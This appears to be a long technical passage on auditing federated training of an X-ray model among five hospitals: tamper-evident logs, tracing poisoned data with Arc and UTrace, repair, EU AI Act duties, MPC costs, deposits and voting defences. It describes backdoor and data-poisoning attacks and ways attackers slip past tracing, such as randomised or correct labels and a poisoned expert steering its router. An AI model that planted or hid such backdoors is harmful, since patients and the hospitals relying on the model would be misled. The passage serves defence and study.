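If hospital D's update is missing from a round, D and the contractor can each blame the other. George and colleagues suggest that a public append-only log could show whether the aggregator left out a submitted update. Such a log accepts new entries but lets others detect any change to old ones. The hospitals will also need the log months later if a doctor reports a wrong prediction and someone has to find the archive, update or calculation that caused it.

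### What one round's entry should hold

| Field | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|
| The participants and their signatures | Establish who took part |
| The root and version of each hospital's dataset | Demand the archive that the hospital used at the time |
| A commitment to each update, with its time of arrival | Check that a hospital has produced the update it really sent |
| Hashes of proofs, attestations and audit results | See which checks each update passed |
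| Rejected updates, with the rule and the measured value | Judge whether the contractor had a reason to leave one out |
| The software version and training settings | Repeat the training with the same code |
| The random challenges | Check that nobody chose the audit samples in advance |
| Hashes of the shared model before and after the round | Link the rounds together and identify the model in use |

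An entry like this takes up a few kilobytes, but five updates a round at 40 megabytes each come to 20 gigabytes over 100 rounds. The hospitals would therefore store the updates elsewhere and put only the commitments in the log. They have to keep the updates for as long as they might need to investigate, because nobody can recover a deleted update from its hash.

To settle the dispute over a missing update, D can send its commitment to the contractor and the other hospitals before the deadline. The contractor returns a signed receipt promising to include D. If the entry then leaves D out without recording a rejection, the receipt is evidence against the contractor. If the contractor refuses to sign a receipt, the other hospitals can confirm that D's commitment arrived on time, and D can resend its update through one of them.

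### When two hospitals see different histories

The contractor can store the entries in a Merkle tree and, after every round, sign a *log head* containing the number of entries, the root and the time. An inclusion proof, the log's version of a membership proof, needs at most ten hashes, or 320 bytes, for a log of 1,000 rounds. A hospital that keeps its latest head can ask for a consistency proof between that head and each newer one. The proof will fail if the contractor has edited or deleted an earlier entry.

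However, the contractor could keep two logs. Suppose it discards hospital D's update in round 3. It shows hospital A an entry listing the update as rejected for being too long, and shows D an entry listing it as accepted. Each log is consistent with its own earlier heads, so both hospitals' checks succeed.

The toy hash from the earlier Merkle tree example shows how the hospitals can catch this. A's entries for four rounds have the hashes 17, 42, 63 and 88, which give the root 74. In D's log the third hash is 20 instead of 63, so the root is 44. When A and D compare their heads, they find the contractor's signature on two different roots for a log of four entries. Unless someone stole the contractor's key, there is no innocent explanation, and the two signed heads are enough to convince an outsider.

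The comparison also works if one hospital is a round ahead. Suppose D's log has a fifth entry with the hash 10. Its new root is 8, the remainder of 3 × 44 + 7 × 10 = 202. A asks the contractor for a consistency proof between its own head and D's. Starting from A's root, 3 × 74 + 7 × 10 = 292 leaves a remainder of 1 instead of 8, so the proof fails. With a real hash function, the contractor could not feasibly find another fifth hash that made the roots agree.

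The contractor cannot merge the two logs afterwards, because every later root depends on the entry for round 3. To hide the difference, it has to keep A and D from ever comparing heads. The hospitals should therefore exchange heads after each round through a channel that the contractor does not run. Email between their data managers would be enough.

### Outside witnesses or a blockchain

The hospitals could also ask outside organisations, such as universities or a regulator, to act as witnesses. Each witness stores the last head it signed. When the contractor presents a new one, the witness checks the consistency proof and signs the new head if the proof is valid. The hospitals accept only heads with enough signatures. If they require $q$ of $n$ witnesses, any two groups of $q$ share at least $2q - n$ members, each of whom would have to sign both histories. With five witnesses and four required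 signatures, the contractor would need three dishonest witnesses to split the log, and the hospitals could continue if one witness was offline.

A blockchain replaces the single operator with a group of computers, called nodes, that each hold a copy of the log and agree on every new entry. In *Blockchain-Enabled Federated Learning*, Rangwala, Venugopal and Buyya (2025) describe a version in which a central aggregator still combines the updates and the blockchain keeps the audit trail, which they consider well suited to consortia whose regulators demand detailed records. With one common family of voting protocols, the number of messages grows with the square of the number of nodes, but this hardly matters for a group of only five nodes.

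| | Log with outside witnesses | Blockchain run by the hospitals | Public blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prevents a split history | Enough honest witnesses | More than two-thirds of the nodes are honest | Honest participants hold most of the computing power or money staked |
| Cost | A short proof and a few signatures per round | Every hospital runs a node and stores every entry | Fees and waiting time |
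| Who can read the entries | The hospitals and the contractor; witnesses need only the heads and proofs | All the hospitals | Anyone, unless the hospitals publish only hashes |
| If the contractor stops working | The log stops until someone takes over | The log continues | The log continues |

Rangwala and colleagues point out that proof of work, in which nodes compete to solve puzzles, uses a lot of energy on calculations that contribute nothing to training, and that it slows every round. A public blockchain also makes withdrawn consent harder to handle, since nobody can delete a salted hash from it.

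Some designs instead choose as leader the participant whose model scores best on a shared test set. The leader combines the updates for that round, and the others vote on the result. Rangwala and colleagues warn that attackers could corrupt the test set or tune their models to inflate their scores. In the X-ray consortium, hospital E's model could have a backdoor and still score best, which would make E the aggregator.

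For five hospitals that know each other, a witnessed log provides most of the benefit of a blockchain and is much simpler. A blockchain makes more sense if they cannot agree on who should run the log. Neither can prove that an entry was true when someone wrote it.

### From a wrong prediction to a partner

Suppose that after 100 rounds of training, a doctor finds that the model called an X-ray healthy when it showed a collapsed lung. The X-ray has a small metal marker in one corner. An investigator could proceed as follows.

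1. Hash the model in use and look for it in the log. If it does not match the final model, someone changed or replaced it after training.
2. Remove the marker from the image and test the model again, then try other X-rays with and without markers. If the marker makes no difference, this may be an ordinary error.
3. Run the saved model from each round on the image to find when the answer changed. This takes only 100 predictions.
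4. Recalculate the average for the rounds around that point from the committed updates. If the result differs from the logged model, the fault lies with the contractor.
5. Leave out each hospital's update in turn and see whether the answer improves.
6. Replay the suspect hospital's training on the archive it registered. If the result differs from its update, the hospital did not follow the procedure.
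7. If the replay matches, compare the archive's labels with patients' charts, and use the provenance records to find out who signed the false ones.

The fifth step is often inconclusive. A backdoor can build up over many rounds, so removing one update may change very little. The investigator could leave E out from the start, but the other hospitals would then have to train again, because their later updates depended on models that E had influenced.

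In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024), Jia, Fang and colleagues present a method that starts from a misclassified input and traces it to malicious participants after the usual defences have failed. They prove that the method can separate honest from malicious participants under a formal definition of poisoning, and report that it worked on five datasets, including against attackers who adapted to it.

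### Arc: audits of hidden training

If the hospitals train inside multi-party computation (MPC), an investigator has no separate updates to compare and is not allowed to look at the data. *Cryptographic Auditing for Collaborative Learning* proposed in 2022 running the audit inside MPC too, to trace a fault to the responsible party without revealing anyone's data. However, hospital E could train on a poisoned archive and then supply a clean one for the audit.

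Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024), in *Holding Secrets Accountable*, solve it with a system called Arc, which links training, prediction and audit through commitments.

1. *Training.* Each hospital commits to its archive, and the computers running the MPC check that the hidden data matches the commitment. They train the model, commit to it and to the random numbers used in training, and sign all the commitments. Each hospital checks that its own is on the list and signs too. The result is a training receipt.
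2. *Prediction.* A clinic submits an X-ray. The computers check the model against the receipt, make the prediction, and add commitments to the X-ray and the answer. The clinic keeps the extended receipt.
3. *Audit.* If the clinic doubts the answer, it presents the receipt. The hospitals enter their archives again and the model's owner enters the model. The computers compare everything with the commitments and only then run the audit.

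If an input does not match, the protocol identifies who supplied it. It also identifies anyone who deliberately stops the audit, so E cannot block an investigation undetected. The clinic can request audits only of predictions it received.

The check that data matches its commitment has to be fast inside MPC, where hashing is slow. In Arc, each hospital publishes a polynomial commitment to the numbers $x_1, \ldots, x_d$ in its archive. At the check, the computers draw a random point $\beta$ and calculate

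$$\rho = \omega + \sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i\,\beta^i$$

where $\omega$ is a random number that the hospital has also committed to, and which hides the sum. The hospital then proves that its committed polynomial gives the same value. Suppose E committed to 2, 3 and 1 but enters 2, 3 and 2 at the audit. At $\beta = 4$ the original numbers give 8 + 48 + 64 = 120 and the new ones give 184, so E cannot produce the proof. The computers only add hidden numbers and multiply them by public ones, which each can do without contacting the others.

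Lycklama and colleagues compared this check with recalculating a standard hash, SHA-3, inside MPC and with making a separate Pedersen commitment for every number. The table gives the time for one pass over the training data on a fast local network, assuming that the computers follow the protocol. Some of the longer times are extrapolations.

| Model | Training in MPC | Added by Arc | Added by SHA-3 | Added by Pedersen commitments |
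|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 3,000 parameters | 119 seconds | 5 seconds | 545 seconds | 570 seconds |
| Digit classifier, 431,000 | 123 minutes | 1.3 minutes | 2.9 hours | 22 hours |
| Picture classifier, 3.9 million | 15 hours | 4.1 minutes | 9.8 hours | 8 days |
| Language model (BERT), 85 million | 5.4 days | 11 minutes | 1.1 days | 16 weeks |

Arc is at most about 10,000 times as fast as the slowest alternative. A clinic's receipt takes 720 bytes per prediction with Arc, 608 bytes with SHA-3, and, for the language model, 11 gigabytes with Pedersen commitments. For a single prediction, Arc's checks take at least ten times as long as the prediction itself.

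Arc can run several kinds of audit:

- *Robustness:* does the answer stay the same when the image changes slightly?
- *Fairness:* does the model treat similar people alike?
- *Explanation:* which features of the input mattered most?
- *Sample attribution:* which training examples influenced the answer?
- *Party attribution:* whose data influenced the answer?

Lycklama and colleagues timed the first four but not party attribution, which the hospitals would need most. Arc does party attribution with the method from the 2022 proposal. The computers train the model a little further so that it "unlearns" one hospital's data, then check whether the wrong answer weakens. They repeat this for each hospital.

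Arc guarantees that the audit uses the original data. It does not guarantee that the audit function blames the right hospital.

### UTrace: finding the owner of the poison

Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) found in *UTrace* that unlearning has a serious weakness when two owners hold the same poison. If hospitals D and E both mislabel X-rays that carry a marker, the backdoor survives the removal of either hospital's archive because the other's copies remain, so both hospitals appear innocent.

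Even retraining from scratch without the suspect does not solve this. Let $\Theta_c$ be the set of models that fit the clean data best and $\Theta_p$ the set that fit the poisoned data best. Rose and colleagues prove that if some model belongs to both sets, then for any mixture with a clean share $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$\arg\min_{\theta}\; \big[\alpha L_c(\theta) + (1-\alpha) L_p(\theta)\big] = \Theta_c \cap \Theta_p$$

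Here $L_c$ and $L_p$ are the model's errors on clean and poisoned data. The best models are the same whatever the proportions of clean and poisoned data, so removing one of two poisoned archives does not change them. Backdoors fit this condition well, because a large network can learn both the normal behaviour and the exception for the trigger.

UTrace instead asks which training examples pushed the model towards the wrong answer. At selected checkpoints $t$ during training, it compares the gradient for each training example $z$ with the gradient for the misclassified input $\hat z$, labelled with the wrong answer:

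$$I(z,\hat z) = \sum_{t} \eta_t \cos\big(\nabla \ell(\theta_t; z),\, \nabla \ell(\theta_t; \hat z)\big)$$

$\theta_t$ is the model at the checkpoint and $\eta_t$ the step size. A high score means training on $z$ moved the model towards the error. Each owner's score is the average of its $k$ highest-scoring examples. Suppose 250 of hospital E's 5,000 images score 0.9 and the rest score 0. The average over the whole archive is 0.045, but the average of the top 32 is 0.9. Another owner's copies of the same images do not lower the score.

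The system saves compressed gradients during training, so the hospitals do not have to supply their archives again. This helps if a hospital has left the consortium or had to delete images. Arc's audits, by contrast, need the original data.

Rose and colleagues tested UTrace on small colour images from ten owners, one to four of whom were malicious. They set the threshold so that an honest owner would be flagged about 0.1 per cent of the time after an ordinary error. The table shows the share of malicious owners that each method caught.

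| Attack | UTrace, one malicious owner | UTrace, four | Unlearning, one | Unlearning, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with false labels | 99.8% | 95.5% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with some labels randomised to defeat unlearning | 99.5% | 95.3% | 22.1% | 0% |
| False labels on one subgroup of pictures | 72.2% | 24.0% | 92.1% | 1.6% |
| Attack on one chosen picture, with correct labels | 50.0% | 0% | 25.0% | 0% |
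| Backdoor with correct labels | 35.3% | 0.2% | 79.4% | 9.4% |

Both methods did badly when attackers left the labels correct and made small changes to the pictures. E's relabelled X-rays resemble the first attack, which UTrace catches well. If E instead placed real markers beside healthy patients, its labels would be correct, and tracing might be much harder.

The ranking of owners was more reliable than the threshold. In the attack on one chosen picture, UTrace always ranked a malicious owner first, even when there were four attackers and the threshold flagged none of them. An investigator could use the ranking to decide whose archive to examine first, without treating it as proof.

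Preparing the gradients for this picture task took 374 hours in MPC, about half as long as preparing for the unlearning method. Each trace then took less than a minute on a fast local network, but more than six hours on a slower long-distance connection with added protection against computers that break the protocol.

UTrace assumes that most owners are honest. It can miss an attack if the model learns the backdoor between saved checkpoints, or if the poison changes how the network represents images without pushing the model directly towards the wrong answer. The owners in these tests had almost the same mix of pictures. Hospitals' images differ more, and an honest specialist hospital might score highly only because its X-rays resemble the one the model got wrong.

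### Accusing the wrong hospital

Even with a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the hospitals may make several false accusations if they investigate many errors. If they traced 1,000 ordinary mistakes, and each of the five hospitals had a 0.1 per cent chance of being flagged each time, they would expect about five false accusations. If only one real attack occurred in the same period, most accusations would be false.

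Someone could also frame a hospital. Rose and colleagues assume that whoever reports an error is honest, but acknowledge that a malicious user could invent errors to incriminate a data owner. Arc's receipts prevent invented predictions, but E could search for a real mistake on an image that resembles hospital B's data and report it.

Even a correct trace identifies where the data came from, but not who poisoned it. Hospital B may have added public X-rays that an outsider had altered, or an employee may have acted alone. The consortium should therefore treat a high score as a reason to replay the training and check the charts. The accused hospital should be able to see the evidence and respond, and someone with no stake in the result should decide.

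### Repairing the model after a finding

The hospitals should first stop using the model for the affected cases. If they recorded which version made each prediction, they can find the patients whose X-rays the faulty version analysed and ask radiologists to check those X-rays again.

*Rollback* restores the last shared model from before the first bad update. It is quick, and the log shows which version to restore. But it discards everything the model learned afterwards, and if E poisoned its archive before round 1, there is no clean version to restore.

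Retraining without the poisoned images is the most thorough repair. If the hospitals trust the rest of E's archive, they can remove just the 250 relabelled X-rays. Otherwise they have to remove all 5,000 of E's images, which may include most of their examples of a rare disease. Unlearning E's data would be faster, but approximate unlearning methods don't guarantee that the backdoor is gone.

*Exclusion* prevents further attacks by E but does not repair the model or remove E's copy of it. It also weakens the remaining group's defences, because Krum is proven to tolerate one dishonest participant only in a group of at least five, and only four would remain. The hospitals should still test the repaired model with the trigger, since another partner may hold the same poisoned data.

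### What the EU's AI Act requires

Some of these records will help the hospitals meet legal duties. The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs an independent conformity assessment. Three of its articles matter most here:

- *Article 10, data governance.* Developers must manage the origin and preparation of their training data. The data has to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and must suit the setting in which people will use the system.
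- *Article 12, logging.* The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- *Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.* The system must perform consistently and have appropriate protection against attacks, including data poisoning and model poisoning.

None of these articles requires a Merkle tree, a zero-knowledge proof or a record of every federated round. Article 12 is mainly about tracing how the system behaves in use, so a perfect training log would not satisfy it on its own. Dataset roots can help document which data the hospitals used, but they cannot show that the data is good enough, which Article 10 also requires. George and colleagues match duties like these to technical evidence, but say that their mapping is not a legal assessment.

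All the Act's rules were originally due to apply by 2 August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), signed on 8 July, amended the Act partly because technical standards and national arrangements for assessing compliance were late. According to George and colleagues, the high-risk requirements now apply from 2 December 2027, but makers of medical devices and other regulated products have until 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, so a group of banks would have to comply before the hospitals.

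The amendment also allows the Commission to limit certain requirements where EU product law already gives equivalent protection. The hospitals' exact duties may therefore change before August 2028. However, the hospitals cannot recreate a missing log later, so they need to start recording before the first round of training.

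## What verification costs and how it affects model quality

Keeping a log adds very little to the work of training, but some other checks use far more computing, network traffic or staff time than training does. The hospitals can meet those demands by spending more or waiting longer. But some checks also change the model, and if one makes it worse at finding collapsed lungs, patients are harmed.

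### Where the time and money go

Zero-knowledge proofs mainly use computing time. They also cause delay, because the smaller hospitals would finish their proofs long before hospital A and have to wait for it. Replay audits need storage. With a checkpoint every 50 steps, the five hospitals together save about 25 gigabytes a round, which they can delete after the audit. Checking labels against patients' charts takes staff time, which is not included in published benchmarks.

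In multi-party computation (MPC), the main overhead is communication. In *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Rare Disease-Associated Cell Subsets via Secure Multi-Party Computation*, Magara, Havemann and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on hidden measurements of patients' cells. Twenty passes over the data took about 1,200 seconds when the three computers were connected at 5 gigabits per second, and about 2,700 seconds at 1 gigabit per second.

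The traffic also depends on how far the hospitals trust those computers. Keller and Sun (2022) report in *Secure Quantized Training for Deep Learning* that, to calculate one exponential on hidden numbers, three computers exchange 16 kilobits if a corrupt one still follows the protocol and 323 kilobits if it may deviate from it. With two computers, the figures are 813 and 121,747 kilobits.

Keller and Sun also compare the rough cost of different operations in MPC:

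| Operation on hidden numbers | Cost compared with multiplying two whole numbers |
|---|---|
| Addition | 0.1 |
| Comparison, or multiplication of fractions | 10 |
| Division, exponential, or one over a square root | 100 |

The computation needed for verification influences how researchers design training. The Adam method needs a division and a square root for every parameter at every step, so Magara and colleagues used a simpler form of gradient descent.

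### Accuracy with fixed-point numbers

MPC and most zero-knowledge proofs use fixed-point numbers, which have a smallest unit. If each training step should change a parameter by 0.3 of that unit, ordinary rounding turns every change into 0 and the parameter never moves. Keller and Sun instead round up with 30 per cent probability, which gives the right change on average.

Keller and Sun trained a digit classifier entirely in secure multi-party computation (MPC) to 99.2 per cent accuracy in 3.5 hours, within 0.2 per cent of the same network with ordinary training. They say that earlier papers that trained digit classifiers in MPC either reported accuracy below 95 per cent or took their accuracy figures from ordinary training. *QUOTIENT* (2019) reports nearly matching ordinary accuracy on four of five datasets. A small network in *MPC-enabled Privacy-Preserving Neural Network Training against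 Malicious Attack* (2020) reached 98.08 per cent accuracy on digits after 16.5 hours, not counting a preparatory phase.

Secure aggregation also needs whole numbers, so each hospital trains normally and then converts its parameters. *DisAgg* (2026) compares federated training with and without this conversion and finds almost no difference, except for one small network that classified pictures into 100 categories and lost about 4 per cent in accuracy. The main cause was limiting every parameter to between −2 and 2, rather than rounding. The hospitals could avoid such a loss by checking how large their parameters get before choosing the range.

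Magara and colleagues' results are more relevant to hospitals because they come from medical data. The researchers compared ordinary training, MPC and PriCell, an earlier system that trains on encrypted data. The table shows accuracy on groups of cells from patients left out of training.

| Training method | Detecting a viral infection | Telling two types of leukaemia and healthy samples apart |
|---|---|---|
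| Ordinary | 72.1% | 100% |
| MPC | 72.7% | 93.5% |
| PriCell | 63.3% | 89.8% |

The MPC version also used a different training method and output layer, so fixed-point arithmetic may not explain the whole loss on the leukaemia task. Both datasets are very small. Each test on the viral infection used six donors, and the results varied by about 14 to 17 percentage points between splits of the data, so the 0.6-point advantage for MPC is not evidence that it performs better.

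### Simpler models and missing partners

PriCell's lower accuracy probably comes from its simpler network. To keep the encrypted calculations manageable, its designers removed the ReLU step, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the constant terms in each layer. Magara and colleagues kept both and did better on the viral infection in nine of ten splits. The X-ray consortium could face a similar choice between a slower proof and a worse model if the fastest proof system did not support the convolutions that image models use.

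Rejecting honest outliers can lower accuracy much more than rounding does. In the digit test described earlier, the median filter reduced accuracy from 98.8 to 80.4 per cent when there was no attacker.

A partner that cannot afford the checks may have to leave, taking its data with it. Suppose the five archives contain 200 X-rays of a rare disease, and 150 of them are at hospital E. Without E, the consortium loses only 5 per cent of its images, so the overall accuracy score might hardly change, but it loses three-quarters of its examples of that disease. The larger hospitals may therefore do better to pay part of E's costs.

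### How often to audit a partner that wants to save money

A deposit can make a small number of audits enough. Suppose a partner gains $g$ if nobody catches it cheating and loses a deposit $D$ if someone does. If the chance of catching it is $p$, its average profit from cheating is

$$(1-p)\,g - pD$$

Cheating does not pay when this is negative, which means

$$p > \frac{g}{g+D}$$

With $g = 10$ and $D = 990$, the threshold is 10/1,000, or 1 per cent. If the partner falsifies a single training step and replay always exposes a false step, $p$ is the share of steps that the auditor re-runs. The hospitals would therefore need the auditor to re-run slightly more than one step in 100.

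Falsifying more steps does not help the partner in this example. If it falsifies 100 steps and saves 10 on each, it gains 1,000 and the threshold rises to 50 per cent. But an auditor who re-runs 1 per cent of the steps has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one false step.

Su and colleagues use a stricter condition in their work on OPFL. A cheating partner keeps what it saved even if the auditor catches it, and an honest partner has a chance $f$ of losing its deposit by mistake. Cheating is then less profitable than honesty when $(p-f)D > g$. With the same numbers and a 1 per cent chance of a mistake, $p$ has to exceed about 2 per cent, twice the previous threshold.

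In their example, a participant skips 100 of its 1,000 rounds. Halving the audit rate from 10 to 5 per cent cuts checking time from 192 to 96 seconds and raises the necessary deposit only from 1.11 to 1.12 times the value of the skipped work. At 1 per cent, the deposit must be 1.76 times that value.

This reasoning does not work for a saboteur. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits of malicious behaviour can be hard to quantify. If a rival manufacturer would pay €1 million to see the X-ray model fail, a deposit of €990 deters hospital E only if the chance of catching it exceeds 99.9 per cent. Someone who wants revenge may not care about the deposit. And if E falsifies its labels before registering its archive, replay cannot expose them, so no deposit is large enough to deter it.

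### Giving each hospital one vote

The hospitals could instead limit how much any one of them can affect the answer. *SafeNet* (Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea, 2022) does this by having each data owner train its own model.

1. Each owner sets aside a tenth of its data for testing and trains a model on the rest.
2. It splits the model and the test data into secret shares for a few computers that run MPC.
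3. The computers test every model on the combined test data and discard any that score below an agreed threshold.
4. For each new case, the remaining models vote.

A dishonest owner can submit any model it likes, but it still has only one vote. If the most common answer gets $c_1$ votes and the next gets $c_2$, the result would stay the same even if

$$t = \left\lceil \frac{c_1 - c_2}{2} \right\rceil - 1$$

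owners were dishonest. The brackets mean rounding up.

Suppose four of the hospitals' models predict a collapsed lung and one predicts "healthy". The gap is 3 votes. Half of that is 1.5, which rounds up to 2, and subtracting 1 gives $t = 1$. Even if one of the four votes is false, replacing it with an honest vote would leave a majority of at least 3–2 for a collapsed lung.

If the vote is 3–2, $t$ is 0. A single dishonest hospital in the majority could have decided the result, because the vote would have been 2–3 if it had voted the other way. The hospitals cannot tell whether this happened, so a radiologist should look at the X-ray.

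The certificate shows that one dishonest hospital did not decide the answer, but the answer may still be wrong. If only hospital E has seen a rare disease, the others may outvote its correct answer 4–1, and their wrong answer would have a certificate of 1. The test in step 3 could also remove E's model, since it rejects models from owners with unrepresentative data as well as from dishonest ones.

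Chaudhari and colleagues tested backdoors with 20 data owners on a task involving two handwritten digits. When one owner poisoned its data, the backdoor always worked in a single model trained on everyone's data in MPC, but it never worked against the vote, even with nine dishonest owners.

The owners lose some accuracy because each model learns from less data. On small colour pictures in ten categories, with ten owners, a single owner's model was right 54 per cent of the time, the vote among the owners' models 62.8 per cent, and one model trained on all the data 65 per cent. The vote was right by a wide enough margin to withstand any one dishonest owner on only 51.9 per cent of the pictures, and any two on 39.8 per cent. Accuracy also fell when the owners' data differed more.

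SafeNet needs much less time and network traffic for training because the owners train their models outside MPC. Training a clothing-recognition network inside MPC, with ten passes over the data on four computers, would take almost four hours and 2.8 terabytes of traffic. SafeNet's MPC stage took six minutes and 76 gigabytes, not counting the owners' own training. Each prediction took 26 milliseconds instead of 3.5 because ten models had to run instead of one. If the owners share a pretrained network and retrain only its last layer, most of that slowdown disappears.

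### Splitting the data into smaller parts

The hospitals could apply the same idea to pooled images. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses a hash of each training example to assign it to one of $k$ groups, trains a model on each group and combines the models' predictions by vote. Adding or removing one example affects only one model, but changing an example can affect two, because the new version may hash to a different group.

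Splitting the training data into more groups lets the models' vote withstand more poisoned examples, but leaves each model less data to learn from. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on 50,000 small colour images.

| Models | Pictures per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Added or removed pictures that the vote withstands for at least half of the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
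| 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None, because accuracy is below half |

On handwritten digits, which are easier to learn, 1,200 models reached 95.9 per cent accuracy, and their predictions for half of the test set withstood the addition or removal of 448 training images.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data. But to cover hospital E's 250 relabelled X-rays, the hospitals would need at least 1,000 models, each trained on about 100 X-rays. This is because the relabelled X-rays count as up to 500 changes, and the vote can withstand at most half as many changes as there are models. With one model per hospital, all 250 false labels would affect only E's vote.

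A variant that defends only against false labels loses much less accuracy. All the models first train on every picture without its label, and then each uses only the labels in its own group. With 1,000 models, the vote was 89 per cent accurate on the colour pictures, and for half of the test set it withstood 392 false labels. The variant assumes that the pictures are trustworthy, so it would not protect against real markers placed beside healthy patients.

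*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by training several models on each example. Larger improvements may require models that learn more from fewer examples. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its unproven conjecture is right, voting among the most data-efficient models comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

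### Models with removable parts

A vote limits a dishonest partner's influence in advance, while *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) makes it possible to remove a partner's contribution afterwards. Every data owner starts with the same public language model and adds a part, called an expert, which it trains on its own data while the public model stays fixed. The owners then combine their experts without further joint training. A component called a router chooses which experts to use for each word fragment.

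In a test with public text and three other collections, the combined model averaged 47.8 across 24 tasks, compared with 36.9 for the public model. A similar model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computing and 51.5 with twice as much. In a larger version, removing the expert trained on news made the model worse at writing news but hardly changed its other scores.

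If hospital E's expert contained a backdoor, the others could delete the expert without retraining the model, but they would lose whatever it had learned about E's rare diseases. Until they noticed the backdoor, the expert might have more influence than a single vote. E trains the part of the router that decides when to use its expert, so E might teach the router to choose that expert whenever the trigger appears. Shi and colleagues did not test poisoned experts or X-rays.

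Sharing an expert also reveals a little of its training data. In an extraction test, the model reproduced 0.7 per cent of the sampled mathematics documents almost exactly, compared with 0.1 per cent for a model not trained on them. Shi and colleagues recommend using differential privacy, which adds noise to limit such leaks, when training on sensitive data.

### Three plans for the five hospitals

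Allen and colleagues call for more rigorous cost comparisons between decentralised and centralised AI, because the industry has mostly shown only that decentralised training is feasible. The estimates below are rough and rest on these assumptions:

- The model has 10 million parameters, and training it takes 100 rounds and 50 hours on one GPU in total.
- A GPU costs €3 an hour and a member of staff €60 an hour.
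- Each image is 1 megabyte, and comparing one label with a patient's chart takes five minutes.
- Setting up the provenance records and the log takes 80 hours of staff time.
- A contract and replay software take another 160 hours. For the hostile plan, the contract takes 40 hours and a reviewed program for attested hardware takes 600.

| | Careless partners | Cost-cutting partners | A hostile partner |
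|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time | 122 hours (€7,300) | 282 hours (€16,900) | 887 hours (€53,200) |
| Extra GPU time | Almost none | 5 minutes | 60 hours (€180) |
| Images sent for checking or training | None | 80 GB | 100 GB |
| Extra storage | 20 GB | 45 GB | 120 GB |
| Delay while staff check labels | A day | A week | A month |
| Continuing cost | None | Deposits of €100,000 | €12,500 a year |

When the main concern is careless partners, each hospital signs its records, registers the root of its archive and runs the same software to look for inverted pixels and duplicate images. Its own staff compare 100 labels with patients' charts. The group tests the shared model on set-aside X-rays and keeps a log of every round. These checks affect the model's accuracy only by correcting mistakes. Nobody checks whether a hospital trained as agreed, and a hospital that lies about its own labels will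 probably go undetected.

When partners might cut costs, an outside auditor compares the labels with the charts. The hospitals also commit to their updates. Each round has a one-in-ten chance of an audit, in which the auditor re-runs two segments from every hospital. If hospital B makes one pass instead of five in every round, the auditor is almost certain to catch it. But over the whole run, about a third of hospital A's images and almost all of hospital E's would pass through the auditor's computer, so the auditor needs legal permission to use them.

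At these prices, B has little reason to skip training, since its entire share of the computing costs about €38. It could save far more by using free software to label its images, because 25,000 careful labels cost €25,000 if each takes one minute. If the chart check has a 50 per cent chance of exposing this, the deposit has to be more than €25,000, or about €1 per image, which comes to €100,000 for the whole group. The hospitals get the money back at the end. This plan can still miss a small number of false labels or a backdoor planted before registration.

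To guard against a hostile partner, the hospitals rent attested machines in a data centre run by a company with no stake in the result, and send their images there encrypted. Software compares all 100,000 labels with the charts, and the auditor reviews the mismatches, assumed to be 2 per cent of the labels. Outside witnesses sign the log. The hospitals train the shared model as usual, and each also trains its own. When the five separate models split 3–2, or their majority disagrees with the shared model, a radiologist decides.

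To get a backdoor past this check, E would need three of the four honest hospitals' models to make the same mistake as its own. Two colluding hospitals would need two honest models to make that mistake, and three would need one. The shared model can also correct the vote's weakness on rare diseases. If it has learned such a disease from E's images, it will disagree with the majority and a radiologist will see the X-ray. Chaudhari and colleagues did not test this combination.

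The continuing cost is based on the hospitals using the model on 50,000 X-rays a year, with a radiologist spending five minutes on each of the 5 per cent referred for review. The share referred could be higher, because in Chaudhari and colleagues' test on colour pictures, about 11 per cent of the votes were right but by too small a margin to rule out the influence of one dishonest owner.

If the hospitals split the €53,200 equally, E pays about €2.13 per image and A about 27 cents. If they split it by archive size, each would pay about 53 cents per image, which would make it easier for E to stay.

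Even this plan does not protect against an undiscovered flaw in the attested hardware, false entries in the charts, or four hospitals colluding. None of the plans includes a zero-knowledge proof of training, because at Kaizen's speed 100 rounds would take hospital A's prover about 35 years.
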